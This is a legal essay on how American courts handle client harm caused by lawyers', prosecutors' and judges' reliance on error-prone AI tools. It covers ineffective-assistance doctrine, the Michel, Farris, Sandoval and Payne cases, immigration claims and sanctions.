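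Conflicts of interest have their own rule, from Cuyler v. Sullivan (1980). The same two lawyers represented John Sullivan and two other men accused of the same murders. The men were tried separately, Sullivan first, and the defence called no witnesses at his trial. One of the lawyers later said that he had not wanted to expose the witnesses before the other two trials. The jury convicted Sullivan, and later juries acquitted the other men. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who did not object at trial must show that an actual conflict of interest adversely affected the lawyer's performance, but need not prove that it changed the verdict.

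A lawyer who owns shares in an AI company might have a conflict of this kind, since using the company's product in a well-publicised trial could raise their value. The defendant would have to show that the conflict affected what the lawyer did or failed to do. In Mickens v. Taylor (2002), the Court cast doubt on whether Cuyler extends beyond lawyers who represent several clients with competing interests, so the defendant might still have to prove prejudice.

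### Errors that lead a client to refuse a plea bargain

Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so an AI error may harm a defendant long before a trial. Lafler v. Cooper (2012) concerned a Michigan man, Anthony Cooper, who had shot a woman in the buttock, hip and abdomen. The prosecution offered to recommend a minimum sentence of 51 to 85 months. Cooper turned the offer down, apparently because his lawyer wrongly told him that the prosecution could not prove intent to kill when the bullets had hit the woman below the waist. A jury convicted him, and the judge gave him a minimum sentence of 185 months.

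The state argued that a fair trial had cured any earlier mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, and adapted the prejudice test to plea bargaining. A defendant who refused an offer on bad advice must show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted it, that the prosecution would not have withdrawn it, that the judge would have approved it, and that the conviction or sentence would have been less severe. The remedy need not be a new trial. The Court told the state to offer Cooper the original deal again and let the trial judge decide what to do about the convictions and sentence if he accepted.

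An AI research tool can easily produce advice like the advice Cooper received. In the public defender's example, a tool cites a Missouri case in support of a temporary insanity defence that the case does not allow. If a lawyer relied on that answer and told a client to refuse a five-year plea offer, and the client then received fifteen years, the client could compare two definite prison terms. This is easier than blaming a conviction on an error at trial, which requires judges to guess what the jury would have done without it. But the client would still have to prove that he would have accepted the offer. Letters or notes from the time help, while a defendant who insisted throughout that he was innocent may struggle to persuade a judge.

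Under Hill v. Lockhart (1985), a client who pleads guilty because of bad advice must instead show a reasonable probability that he would otherwise have insisted on going to trial. An AI tool could cause this kind of harm by leaving a good defence off a list, and a client who has never heard of the defence is unlikely to complain.

### United States v. Michel

The best-known ruling on an AI error under *Strickland* is *USA v Michel* (2024), from the U.S. District Court in Washington, D.C. Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, a founding member of the hip-hop group the Fugees, took millions of dollars from the Malaysian financier Jho Low. He passed some of it to Barack Obama's 2012 campaign through other people, and later lobbied the Trump administration on behalf of Low and the Chinese government. In April 2023 a jury convicted him on ten counts. His new lawyers asked for a new trial and gave nine reasons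 why his trial lawyer, David Kenner, and the rest of the defence team had been ineffective. The first was the use of AI to write the closing argument.

The tool came from a company called EyeLevel. Alon Israely, a lawyer on the defence team, testified that the team had used it to make sure it was not missing anything. But in the prompt, the team described the user as a passionate lawyer who believed in the client's innocence, and asked for a powerful, emotional closing argument that worked in lyrics from "Ghetto Superstar" by the Fugees. The tool returned a short speech about the presumption of innocence and Michel's rise from humble beginnings. The output was dated 20 April 2023, the day Kenner gave his closing argument.

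Kenner used much of the second half, with small changes. The tool had included a line from Puff Daddy's "I'll Be Missing You" without naming the artist, and Kenner kept it and told the jury it was by the Fugees. He admitted at a hearing in January 2024 that he had not caught the mistake. The ruling does not mention that "Ghetto Supastar" (the correct spelling) is not a Fugees song either. Michel released it under his own name in 1998. That error was already in the instruction, so it came from the defence team rather than the AI.

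Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected the AI claim because Michel had not shown prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently if Kenner had credited the lyric to the right artist. She also noted that the passage from the tool contained only general appeals to sympathy and did not discuss the evidence. She did not decide whether a competent lawyer would have used the tool as Kenner did.

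That comparison was too narrow. Michel complained about the whole closing argument, which he said had ignored critical weaknesses in the government's case. In the borrowed passage, his lawyer told the jurors to consider the inconsistencies in the prosecution's case but did not name one. A lawyer writing the ending himself could have reminded them of two or three. Simple Justice made a similar complaint, that AI could at best produce a generic approximation of a persuasive closing. The lack of evidence in the passage is therefore a weak reason to call it harmless, because leaving the evidence out may have harmed the client.

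Michel would very probably have lost on the broader comparison too. The judge considered the rest of the closing separately, and Kenner gave a reason for each argument that Michel criticised. For example, Kenner had argued that Michel was conning Low out of money by promising a photograph with Obama, and so had never agreed with Low to break election law. Kenner could have said more clearly that Michel did not act under China's direction or control, but the judge held that a closing argument is not deficient merely because it could have been clearer. The government also had so much evidence that a better ending to the closing would probably not have changed the verdict. Michel had testified that he gave other people money to donate in their own names because he had reached his own limit, and seven of the donors testified as well.

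Michel also argued that his lawyers had a financial interest in the tool, which would have brought the case under Cuyler. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fugees Rapper Pras Michel Not Entitled to New Trial* reproduces this part of the ruling. Shortly after the trial, EyeLevel issued a press release about what it called the first use of AI in a federal trial. In it, Kenner called the system "an absolute game changer for complex litigation". The release named CaseFile Connect, which Kenner and Israely each owned part of, as EyeLevel's technology partner. Neither man had a stake in EyeLevel, although both were good friends of one of its founders. Israely explained that he had asked for CaseFile Connect to be mentioned to get free publicity for it.

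Kollar-Kotelly found no actual conflict because there was no financial interest in EyeLevel. That reasoning leaves out the publicity, which had value for CaseFile Connect and depended on the defence having used the tool. But Michel would still have needed evidence that the hope of publicity made Kenner's work worse, and he could point only to a short passage of generic prose.

The judge sentenced Michel to 14 years in prison in November 2025 (Kunzelman, *Fugees rapper sentenced to 14 years in prison for illegally funneling millions*, 2025), and he appealed the next month. His lawyers still blamed ineffective counsel when they asked for bail during the appeal (Complex, *Pras Michel Fights to Stay Free While Appealing 14-Year Federal Prison Sentence*). The appeals court denied the request in March (MLex, *Rap star Pras Michel denied bail pending appeal by US appeals court*, 2026), and he entered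 a prison in Arizona on 30 April (TheGrio, *Fugees rapper Pras Michel reports to federal prison to begin 14-year sentence*, 2026). A defendant who wants bail at that stage normally has to show that the appeal raises a substantial question, so the refusal was a bad sign for Michel, but it did not decide the appeal. There is no public report of a decision on the appeal.

Michel also seems to be the only widely reported decision on an ineffective-assistance claim about AI. One likely reason is that other courts have found the errors while the appeal was still open, before the client needed to bring such a claim. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that New Mexico's highest court found police testimony invented by ChatGPT in a murder appeal. In United States v. Farris, the federal appeals court removed an appointed lawyer over AI-drafted briefs, according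 to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Another reason may be that challenges to convictions often begin years after the trial, and many trials that involved AI tools are still recent.

### An invented case and a missing witness

Suppose a jury convicts a man of burglary, and on appeal his lawyer argues that the police needed a warrant to search his garage. The brief relies on a case that a chatbot invented. The court finds that the case does not exist and upholds the conviction.

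The lawyer's performance was almost certainly deficient, because there is no strategic reason to cite a case that does not exist and the lawyer could have checked it in a minute. Prejudice is harder to prove. On a claim about an appeal, the man has to show a reasonable probability that he would have won with a competent brief. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this standard in *Smith v. Robbins* (2000). The invented case supported his argument, so removing it makes the brief weaker. He also cannot argue that the judges might have believed the case was real and ruled for him, because O'Connor wrote in *Strickland* that a defendant has no right to the luck of a lawless decision.

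The convicted person needs to find something real that the lawyer missed. He has a good claim if, for example, a real decision required a warrant in a case like his and an ordinary search would have found it. He has no claim if the judges did their own research and found that the law was against him. This is probably common, because many lawyers may end up with invented cases when no real ones support their argument.

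The man would be better off if the court had responded more harshly by dismissing the appeal because of the fabrication, as the Alabama Supreme Court did in the civil case of Ibach. In Roe v. Flores-Ortega (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who loses an entire appeal because a lawyer failed to file it must show only that he would have appealed, not that the appeal would have succeeded. A dismissal over invented cases also deprives the client of the whole appeal, so courts could reasonably treat it the same way, though the Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

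Now suppose the error happened before the trial, as in the example of the forty police reports. The lawyer read only the AI summary, which left out the neighbour who could place the defendant at home on the evening of the burglary. The lawyer never spoke to the neighbour, and the jury convicted.

This claim is harder to discover but much stronger, because defence lawyers have a duty to investigate and the reports were in the lawyer's own files. In Rompilla v. Beard (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that lawyers in a Pennsylvania death-penalty case performed deficiently by not reading the court file on an earlier conviction, although they knew the prosecution would use it. A lawyer who has forty reports on the charged crime itself has at least as much reason to read them.

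To show prejudice, the man needs to establish a reasonable probability that the neighbour's testimony would have changed the verdict, but he does not have to prove his innocence. Whether he can do this depends on the rest of the evidence. If the prosecution relied on one stranger who saw the burglar for a few seconds, a neighbour with no reason to lie could easily have given the jury a reasonable doubt. If the police found the defendant's fingerprints inside the house and the stolen laptop in his car, a judge will probably conclude that the neighbour was lying or remembered the wrong evening. The man also has to produce the neighbour, or at least a sworn statement, perhaps years later.

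A convicted person does not have to prove that AI was involved, but proving it may help. When the record doesn't show why a lawyer did not call a witness, courts tend to presume that the lawyer knew about the witness and had a reason. If the lawyer relied on an AI summary that left the witness out, a saved copy is good evidence that the lawyer never decided whether to call them. Michel's new lawyers could show exactly what EyeLevel's tool had written because the defence team still had the output, with its date and time. A client whose lawyer used a chatbot on a personal phone and deleted the conversation will not have that evidence.

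### Can relying on an unchecked tool count as strategy?

In the case of the missing neighbour, the prosecution can argue that using the software was a strategic choice, even though the lawyer never chose to ignore the neighbour. Courts respect lawyers' decisions about how to spend their time, and a public defender with a hundred open cases who uses software to read police reports has more time to interview witnesses and prepare cross-examination.

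Under *Strickland*, a lawyer's decision not to investigate further must itself be reasonable. In *Wiggins v. Smith* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to two Maryland lawyers who had learned a little about their client's terrible childhood and stopped looking. They later said they had chosen to focus on a different argument. The Court concluded that they had stopped because of inattention rather than considered judgment, so the strategy they described did not protect them. A lawyer who accepts an AI summary because it looks complete is in much the same position.

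Hinton v. Alabama (2014) comes even closer to a research error. Anthony Ray Hinton was on trial for two murders, and the prosecution's case depended on matching bullets to a revolver. His lawyer wanted a better firearms expert but believed the state would pay no more than $1,000. He was wrong, because the law had changed and he had not looked it up. The Court said it would not second-guess a lawyer's choice of expert, but it held that failing to do basic research on an important point of law was deficient performance. If judges treat AI tools as they treat experts, a lawyer will be free to pick a mediocre product but not to rely on its account of the law without looking at a statute or a case.

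According to the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract if he or she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of documents and found them accurate. Under *Strickland*, bar association standards are only guides, but judges use them as evidence of what competent lawyers do.

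The Michel ruling gives some support to this approach. Kenner had handed much of the trial preparation to contract lawyers from a document-review company, and Michel argued that they were too inexperienced. Kollar-Kotelly replied that courts judge a defence team's performance as a whole, and that Kenner had supervised the contract lawyers, who sent him their outlines for cross-examination. A court could apply the same reasoning to software whose work the lead lawyer reviews, though it would be less helpful to a lawyer who reviews nothing.

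So a lawyer who uploads forty reports to an untested tool and reads only the summary should not be able to defend that as a strategic choice. A lawyer who has tested the tool, reads the main witnesses' reports and spot-checks the others has a serious argument, even if the neighbour's statement was in a report that nobody opened. That is probably the right result if the question is whether the lawyer was competent. But the client is equally badly off in both cases, and in the second he would lose his claim even if the neighbour's testimony would clearly have changed the verdict.

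Professional norms may also change. As the tools improve and more lawyers accept Clark's view that defenders have a duty to use them, an uncaught error will look less like incompetence and more like a mistake a careful lawyer could make. There should be fewer errors by then, but clients harmed by the remaining ones will find it harder to win a new trial.

### How often these claims succeed

Courts reject the great majority of ineffective-assistance claims. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' national sample of criminal appeals that state courts resolved in 2010, the reversal rate on this issue was 3.6 per cent. A study by the National Center for State Courts found that 8 per cent of such claims led to relief. There seems to be no newer national figure, and neither study covers AI errors, which are too recent.

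These figures don't measure the chance that a good claim will win, because they also count weak ones. Prisoners have reason to raise the issue even when their case is thin. Many write their own petitions and lose nothing by adding a claim, and this one is among the few ways to revive an argument that a trial lawyer forgot to make. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if ninety of every hundred claims were hopeless and four of the other ten succeeded, the overall success rate would be 4 per cent, while the rate for strong claims would be 40 per cent.

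The 2010 figure is also limited because the appeals data leave out many claims that depend on what a lawyer failed to find, which is the kind an AI omission would produce. Judges on an ordinary appeal normally look only at the trial record. They can see that a lawyer failed to object to a question, but not that forty police reports in the lawyer's office mentioned a neighbour. Many courts therefore tell defendants to save claims about a lawyer's errors for a later proceeding, where they can present new evidence.

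Emily West of the Innocence Project (2010) partly avoided the problem of weak claims by studying only people who turned out to be innocent, the first 255 people in the United States cleared by DNA testing. Of these, 54 had argued at some point that their lawyers were ineffective, and the courts had rejected the claims of 44 of them (81 per cent). All 54 had been wrongly convicted, so a good lawyer would presumably have had at least some chance of getting a different verdict.

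The study gives some support to Marshall's practical objection. Judges who want to know whether an error mattered have to compare it with the other evidence, and in these cases that evidence pointed to the wrong person. A mistaken eyewitness makes the prosecution's case look strong, and so makes the lawyer's failure to find an alibi witness look harmless. But the result does not prove that the courts were wrong 44 times. An innocent person can have a competent lawyer and still lose, for instance because a victim sincerely identifies the wrong man. Some of the 54 may have complained about a minor error that had nothing to do with the wrongful conviction. DNA cases are also unusual, since most involve rape or murder and depend on biological evidence that someone happened to keep.

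### Claims that come too late

A defendant may not discover an AI omission until years after the trial, when procedural rules can matter more than the error. States usually expect a prisoner to raise ineffective assistance in the first proceeding after the appeal, and under *Coleman* the prisoner bears the risk that a lawyer at that stage will fail to raise it.

Martinez v. Ryan began in Arizona, which did not let Luis Martinez challenge his trial lawyer's performance on appeal. His lawyer in the next proceeding told the court she had found no claim worth making. When a new lawyer later tried to raise the trial lawyer's failings, it was too late. The U.S. Supreme Court responded by making the exception, which applies only if the claim against the trial lawyer has some merit. Trevino v. Thaler (2013) extended it to states such as Texas, which allow the claim on appeal in theory but make it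 nearly impossible in practice.

The Martinez exception covers only claims about trial lawyers. In Davila v. Davis (2017), the Supreme Court refused, five to four, to extend it to claims about appeal lawyers. Martinez might therefore be available to a client whose trial lawyer relied on a faulty AI summary, but not to one whose appeal lawyer cited an invented case.

Shinn v. Ramirez also came from Arizona. One of the two prisoners, Barry Jones, was on death row for the murder of his girlfriend's four-year-old daughter. His trial lawyer had not properly investigated the medical evidence about when the girl was injured, and his next lawyer had not raised that failure. A federal judge heard the medical evidence and ordered a new trial. In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It held that a federal statute makes prisoners answerable for a lawyer's failure to present evidence in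 state court, so the judge should not have considered the new evidence in deciding whether Jones's trial lawyer had been ineffective. The statute's exceptions are very narrow. Jones left prison in 2023, but only because Arizona's attorney general agreed to let him plead guilty to a lesser charge.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that a claim about a trial lawyer's failure to investigate nearly always depends on evidence outside the trial record. Shinn therefore usually prevents a prisoner from proving the claim that Martinez lets him bring. Federal relief was already rare before Shinn. Nancy King, Fred Cheesman and Brian Ostrom (2007), in *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts*, sampled more than 2,000 petitions from state prisoners not sentenced to death and found that judges had granted fewer than one in 200, counting all kinds of claims.

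The convicted man's claim therefore depends almost entirely on the first lawyer who takes over the case after the appeal. That lawyer has to read the forty police reports, find the neighbour and file a sworn statement with the state court. If that lawyer is also short of time and uploads the reports to a similar AI tool, the summary may leave out the neighbour again, and a federal judge will then usually have to decide the claim without the neighbour's testimony.

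## When do courts repair an AI error without proof that it changed the outcome?

Courts sometimes give a client a new lawyer, a new brief or a new ruling without asking whether the AI error affected the result. Three American appeals courts did this for criminal defendants in 2026. In each case the appeal was still open, and the judges could find the error by looking up a source. The defendants didn't have to show prejudice under *Strickland*, but none has won a shorter sentence or a new trial.

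### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky. The judge decided that Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which added two levels to the score that federal guidelines use to recommend a prison term and typically lengthens the recommended term by about a quarter. Farris appealed, still represented by Steven Howe, the lawyer the trial court had appointed for him.

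According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Howe then had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters assistant, to produce a draft of his first brief. He worked on the draft for six hours but did not check it properly, and he prepared the reply brief the same way. The judges became suspicious because the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited. He had also misdescribed two real decisions. He wrote that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed an increase like Farris's, when it had upheld one.

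On 23 February the court ordered Howe to explain himself and to supply a copy of every authority he had cited. He admitted the errors. On 3 April the court removed him, refused to pay him for the appeal, locked his briefs, and told the clerk to appoint a new lawyer and set new deadlines.

If the judges had missed the errors and ruled against Farris, he would have needed to prove prejudice. That could have been difficult, since one of the two decisions Howe relied on reached the opposite result and the other was decided on an unrelated point. But judges do not need proof of prejudice to replace an appointed lawyer during an appeal. The Criminal Justice Act, the federal statute that pays for appointed lawyers, lets them do so whenever it is in the interests of justice.

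The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that Farris still lost time. It has not said whether his sentence was correct. If he eventually wins a shorter sentence, it will make up for the delay only if he has not already served more than the new term.

### State v. Sandoval

The brief in the New Mexico murder appeal contained invented testimony, which a judge can check only against the trial transcript. Oscar Renee Sandoval is serving a life sentence for killing his wife. His appeal lawyer, Stephen Aarons, had a private practice in Santa Fe. KSL reported that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed that it would write "a bulletproof summary".

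According to the court's written order, as described in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), Aarons's brief cited four witnesses who did not exist, two of them supposedly police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Some of the false testimony was bad for Sandoval. For example, the brief claimed that a man named Danny Stanton had testified that Sandoval threatened him. Cole (2026), in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal*, describes Stanton as invented, but the order does not list him among the fabricated witnesses.

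The justices discovered the false testimony themselves, according to *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper ‘Supervision’ of Generative AI Output*, a post by a company that sells legal training. They called Aarons to a hearing on 21 August. He admitted that he had not checked the brief, and that he had not told Sandoval about the errors or the court's demand for an explanation. He had spoken only to Sandoval's family, and told them only that there was a problem with a brief.

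The court held Aarons in contempt and barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end. It struck every brief in the appeal and appointed the state public defender's office, where Kim Chavez Cook took over the case. The court did not require Sandoval to show that the false testimony would have hurt his appeal. He seems to have known little or nothing about his lawyer's conduct, and the court did not hold it against him. Affable Avenue may have known just as little in the Flycatcher case, but the judge there entered a default judgment against it.

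Sandoval's appeal has to start again with new briefs. The New Mexico Supreme Court expects to hear it during the 2026–27 term and promises to decide that term's cases by 15 July 2027 (*NM Supreme Court hears cases in September to begin its 2026-2027 term*, 2026). Sandoval received his life sentence in 2025, so he may wait about two years for a ruling on his first appeal, though some of that wait would have happened anyway.

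### Payne v. State

In a Georgia case, the prosecution made the error. Hannah Payne had used her car to block in Kenneth Herring, who was leaving the scene of a traffic accident, and then shot him. She said she acted in self-defence. A jury convicted her of murder and false imprisonment, and the court sentenced her to life plus 13 years.

Payne asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft both the prosecution's response and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and she did not check the citations. American judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, which they then edit or simply sign. On 12 September 2025 the judge denied Payne's request in an order that Leslie had largely written and that still contained the false citations.

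The errors came out when the Georgia Supreme Court heard Payne's appeal on 18 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Nels Peterson, who told Leslie that the order had at least five citations to nonexistent cases. At least five other citations were to cases that did not support the point, and three quotations were invented. Leslie replied that she did not believe those citations had been in the version she submitted. The justices pointed out that the same cases were in her briefs.

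In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, Justice Benjamin Land (2026) writes that Leslie then admitted using AI and identified 12 further cases in her trial-court filings that did not support her arguments. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. On 5 May the court suspended her from practising before it for six months, cancelled the order denying a new trial and told the trial court to write a new order, which neither side's lawyers may draft. Two justices dissented in part, objecting only to the court's admonishment of the district attorney.

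Appeals courts usually uphold a correct ruling even if the judge gave a bad reason for it. The Georgia Supreme Court could therefore have ignored the invented cases, applied the real law and decided for itself whether Payne should have a new trial. The opinion does not discuss this option.

But there is a good argument for sending the case back. Payne claims on appeal that her trial lawyer was ineffective, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* (2026). Such claims often depend on whether the judge believes the lawyer's explanation for a decision, and appeals courts normally defer to the judge who heard the testimony. If the judge signed the prosecutor's order without noticing that some of the cases it cited did not exist, it is reasonable to doubt how carefully the judge considered the rest.

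The Georgia Supreme Court excused Payne only from proving that the prosecutor's false citations had affected the ruling. She still has to prove prejudice on her claim about the trial lawyer. She has also lost months, and the trial court may reject her request again, this time citing real cases, in which case she would need another appeal.

### AI errors by judges' staff

Judges' own offices have made similar mistakes with AI. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a defence lawyer pointed out false quotations and misstated case outcomes. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The first version had named the wrong parties and described testimony that was not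 in the record. The judges later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for the New Jersey opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the Mississippi order.

Nobody had to prove that these errors had changed the rulings. Under the rule from *Link*, clients are responsible for their lawyers' mistakes, but no rule makes them responsible for a judge's. Both rulings were also provisional, so a judge could revise them at any time before the final judgment.

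Correcting a judge's error is harder once a civil case is over. In Kemp v. United States (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge's legal error counts as a "mistake" under Rule 60(b), so a party can ask the court to reopen the judgment, but only within a year. If nobody discovers until after that deadline that the judge relied on an invented case, the judgment will probably stand.

A corrected ruling may also reach the same result, as Wingate's did. That result may be right, but a judge who has already decided a question is somewhat tempted to look for real cases that support the old answer. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court reduced the risk of another careless order by forbidding the lawyers to write it. Assigning a different judge would have given Payne a more independent decision, but the new judge would have had to learn the record of a murder trial.

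### Harmless error and the burden of proof

When an appeals court finds an error in a trial, it usually asks whether the error was harmless, meaning it did not affect the verdict. Who has to prove this depends partly on who made the error.

The leading case is Chapman v. California (1967). Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale were tried for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither testified, and the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury to treat their silence as a sign of guilt. California law allowed this at the time, but while their appeal was pending, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in another case that such comments violate the Constitution. California's highest court upheld the convictions anyway because it considered the comments harmless.

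The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Black, who had dissented in *Link*, wrote that the side that benefited from a constitutional error must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. A few errors, such as a biased judge, require a new trial even if the evidence of guilt is overwhelming.

Whether *Chapman* or *Strickland* applies can decide a case. Suppose a prosecutor in a burglary trial reads the jury an AI summary that quotes a witness who never testified. The judge allows it over the defence's objection, violating the defendant's right to question the witnesses against him. Under *Chapman*, the prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the quotation made no difference. If the defence lawyer's AI summary left out a helpful witness instead, as in the case of the missing neighbour, the defendant must prove prejudice under *Strickland*.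 If the judges see a small but real chance that the verdict would have been different, the defendant gets a new trial for the prosecutor's error but not for the defence lawyer's.

A defence lawyer who does not object to an error at trial can also shift the burden of proof to the client. In federal court, the defendant then usually has to prove that the error affected the outcome, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in United States v. Olano (1993). A lawyer who relies on an AI tool for a list of possible objections may therefore make the prosecution's errors harder to challenge if the list is incomplete.

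A defendant sometimes has to prove that an error mattered even when the prosecution was at fault. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that favours the defendant. If they don't, the defendant must still show a reasonable probability of a different result, the same standard as in *Strickland*. So if a prosecutor's document-sorting software marks an alibi witness's statement as irrelevant and the defence never receives it, the defendant has to prove that the statement mattered. This is hard to justify, because the prosecution chose the software and the defendant had no chance to check its work.

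The courts in *Farris*, *Sandoval* and *Payne* used their power to manage cases and lawyers instead of applying the harmless-error rule, and they had not yet decided whether anything had gone wrong at trial or sentencing. That power gives judges more freedom than *Chapman* or *Strickland*, but clients have less certainty because another court can use the same power to dismiss an appeal.

### Why some clients get a repair and others don't

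In all three cases the judges noticed the error before deciding the appeal, so they had no final decision to undo. The error was also visible in a document, and repairing it took little work compared with a second jury trial. Justice O'Connor's worries about finality in *Carrier* and *Strickland* have much less force at that stage.

But courts do not always repair an early, visible error. Three weeks after *Farris*, the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Ibach v. Stewart* over fake AI citations. Laurie Ibach and Mark Campbell had accused their uncle of breaching his duties as trustee of their grandparents' trusts, according to Elder Law Answers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations*. Oregon's Supreme Court first addressed AI fabrications on 5 June, when it dismissed a petition in one case and struck a response to a petition in another (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon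 Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*).

The constitutional right to counsel probably explains much of the difference between *Ibach* and the two cases in which defence lawyers made the errors. If the Sixth Circuit had dismissed Farris's appeal because of Howe's briefs, Farris could have relied on *Roe v. Flores-Ortega* to claim ineffective assistance, perhaps without showing that he would have won. Replacing Howe was fairer to Farris and probably quicker than dealing with that claim later. Ibach and Campbell had no constitutional right to a lawyer, so the Alabama court could dismiss their appeal without risking a later claim of ineffective assistance.

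Civil litigants do better when the other side made the error. In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce. The judge's order, which the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared, cited two nonexistent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back, much as the state's Supreme Court later did for Payne. The wife did not have to prove that real cases would have led to a different ruling.

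The judges could not sensibly decide Farris's appeal from his briefs, which contained false information about their own decisions. A poor but honest brief at least contains real law for them to consider. One could object that Farris got more than he deserved, since a client whose lawyer writes a poor but honest brief has to accept it, while Farris gets a second lawyer who may think of better arguments. But the burden on everyone else was modest, and Howe had no incentive to file such briefs for another client, since he lost his fee and the case.

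It is more troubling that obvious mistakes left Farris better off than an omission would have. If CoCounsel had quoted every source correctly but left his best argument out of the draft, the judges would have had little reason to replace Howe, and Farris would have had to prove prejudice if he lost the appeal.

Judges can reduce this problem by looking for more errors once they find one. The Sixth Circuit asked Howe whether he had used AI in the trial court too. He replied that his office had acquired CoCounsel only after those proceedings ended. If he had said yes, Farris's new lawyer would have had a reason to reread the original documents for what the tool had missed.

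### Immigration and detention

People facing deportation have weaker protection against a lawyer's AI error. Deportation is a civil matter in American law, so the Sixth Amendment right to counsel does not apply. A person may hire a lawyer, but the government normally does not have to pay for one. But most federal appeals courts have held that a lawyer's incompetence can make a deportation hearing so unfair that it violates due process.

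Matter of Lozada (1988) sets out how to make that claim. Lozada's lawyer had failed to file a brief with the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, and the Board had dismissed the appeal. When it later refused to reopen the case, the Board said that a client making this claim must give a sworn statement of what the lawyer agreed to do, tell the lawyer about the accusation and allow time for an answer, and either complain to the lawyer's disciplinary body or explain why not. The client must also show prejudice, which the appeals courts define in different ways.

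These steps protect lawyers from false accusations, a legitimate concern when the client's account may be the only evidence, but they are hard to complete for someone who does not know about the error. Suppose an asylum seeker's lawyer uses AI to summarise her 30-page statement, and the summary leaves out a beating by the police. The lawyer never mentions the beating, and the judge orders her deportation. She normally has 90 days from the final order to ask for the case to be reopened. In that time she has to discover the omission, probably hire another lawyer and complete the *Lozada* steps, perhaps from a detention centre. Courts can sometimes extend the deadline, but the government may deport her in the meantime.

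Dehghani v. Castro shows how quickly it can become too late to repair an error. Azadeh Dehghani was in a New Mexico detention centre under a procedure that lets an immigration officer remove someone who arrives without proper documents. She challenged her detention in federal court in January 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) gives the sequence of events. On 24 February the court asked her lawyer, Felipe Millan, to explain in writing why it had power to hear the case. Millan misread the order and twice asked the court to bring her to a hearing that it had not scheduled. The government removed her from the country on 25 February.

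The court then asked whether the case could continue without her. Millan paid a freelance lawyer, whom he found through the company LAWCLERK, $750 for a brief, changed little except the formatting, and filed it on 7 March. He had not read the cases it cited. Three days later the government's lawyers told the court they could not find many of them. At least six did not exist, and Millan later conceded that the quotations from the other thirteen were also false. The judge thought ChatGPT or a similar program had probably invented the six cases, but nobody confirmed it. The freelancer said LAWCLERK's policy had required her working documents to be destroyed.

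The false citations cannot have caused Dehghani's removal, because Millan filed them ten days after it. But they put at risk her one remaining argument, that the court could still help her while she was abroad. Millan filed a corrected brief on 14 March, a week after the faulty one. This repair was much faster than those Farris, Sandoval or Payne received, but by then Dehghani had been out of the country for more than two weeks.

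## Do fines and discipline help the client?

Judges usually respond to fabricated citations by punishing the lawyer. The client rarely receives any money from a fine, and may lose a brief, a lawyer or several months because of the punishment. The main argument for sanctions is that they make other lawyers more careful, which would protect later clients.

### Who receives the money

Rule 11 is the best-known federal power to punish a lawyer for a bad filing. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. A lawyer who never looked up the cases breaks the rule even if the mistake was honest. A judge may impose no more than is needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing. If the judge raised the problem, any fine goes to the court. If the opponent raised it, the judge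 can make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees, but the opponent must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. The rule has no provision for paying the lawyer's own client.

Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a judge can order a lawyer who "unreasonably and vexatiously" prolongs a case to pay the resulting costs and fees personally. That money normally goes to the opponent too, but at least the client doesn't have to pay it.

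Courts also have an inherent power, not set out in any rule, to control their own proceedings. A judge can use it to remove a lawyer or even dismiss the case, but normally has to find bad faith or something close to it. State disciplinary authorities act separately and can reprimand lawyers, suspend them or take away their licences. A suspended lawyer loses income, and current clients have to find another lawyer.

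The largest payments go to opponents. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported in December 2025 that opposing lawyers had learned to ask for the cost of contesting motions containing AI errors. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists a Colorado lawsuit in which the judge fined a lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs.

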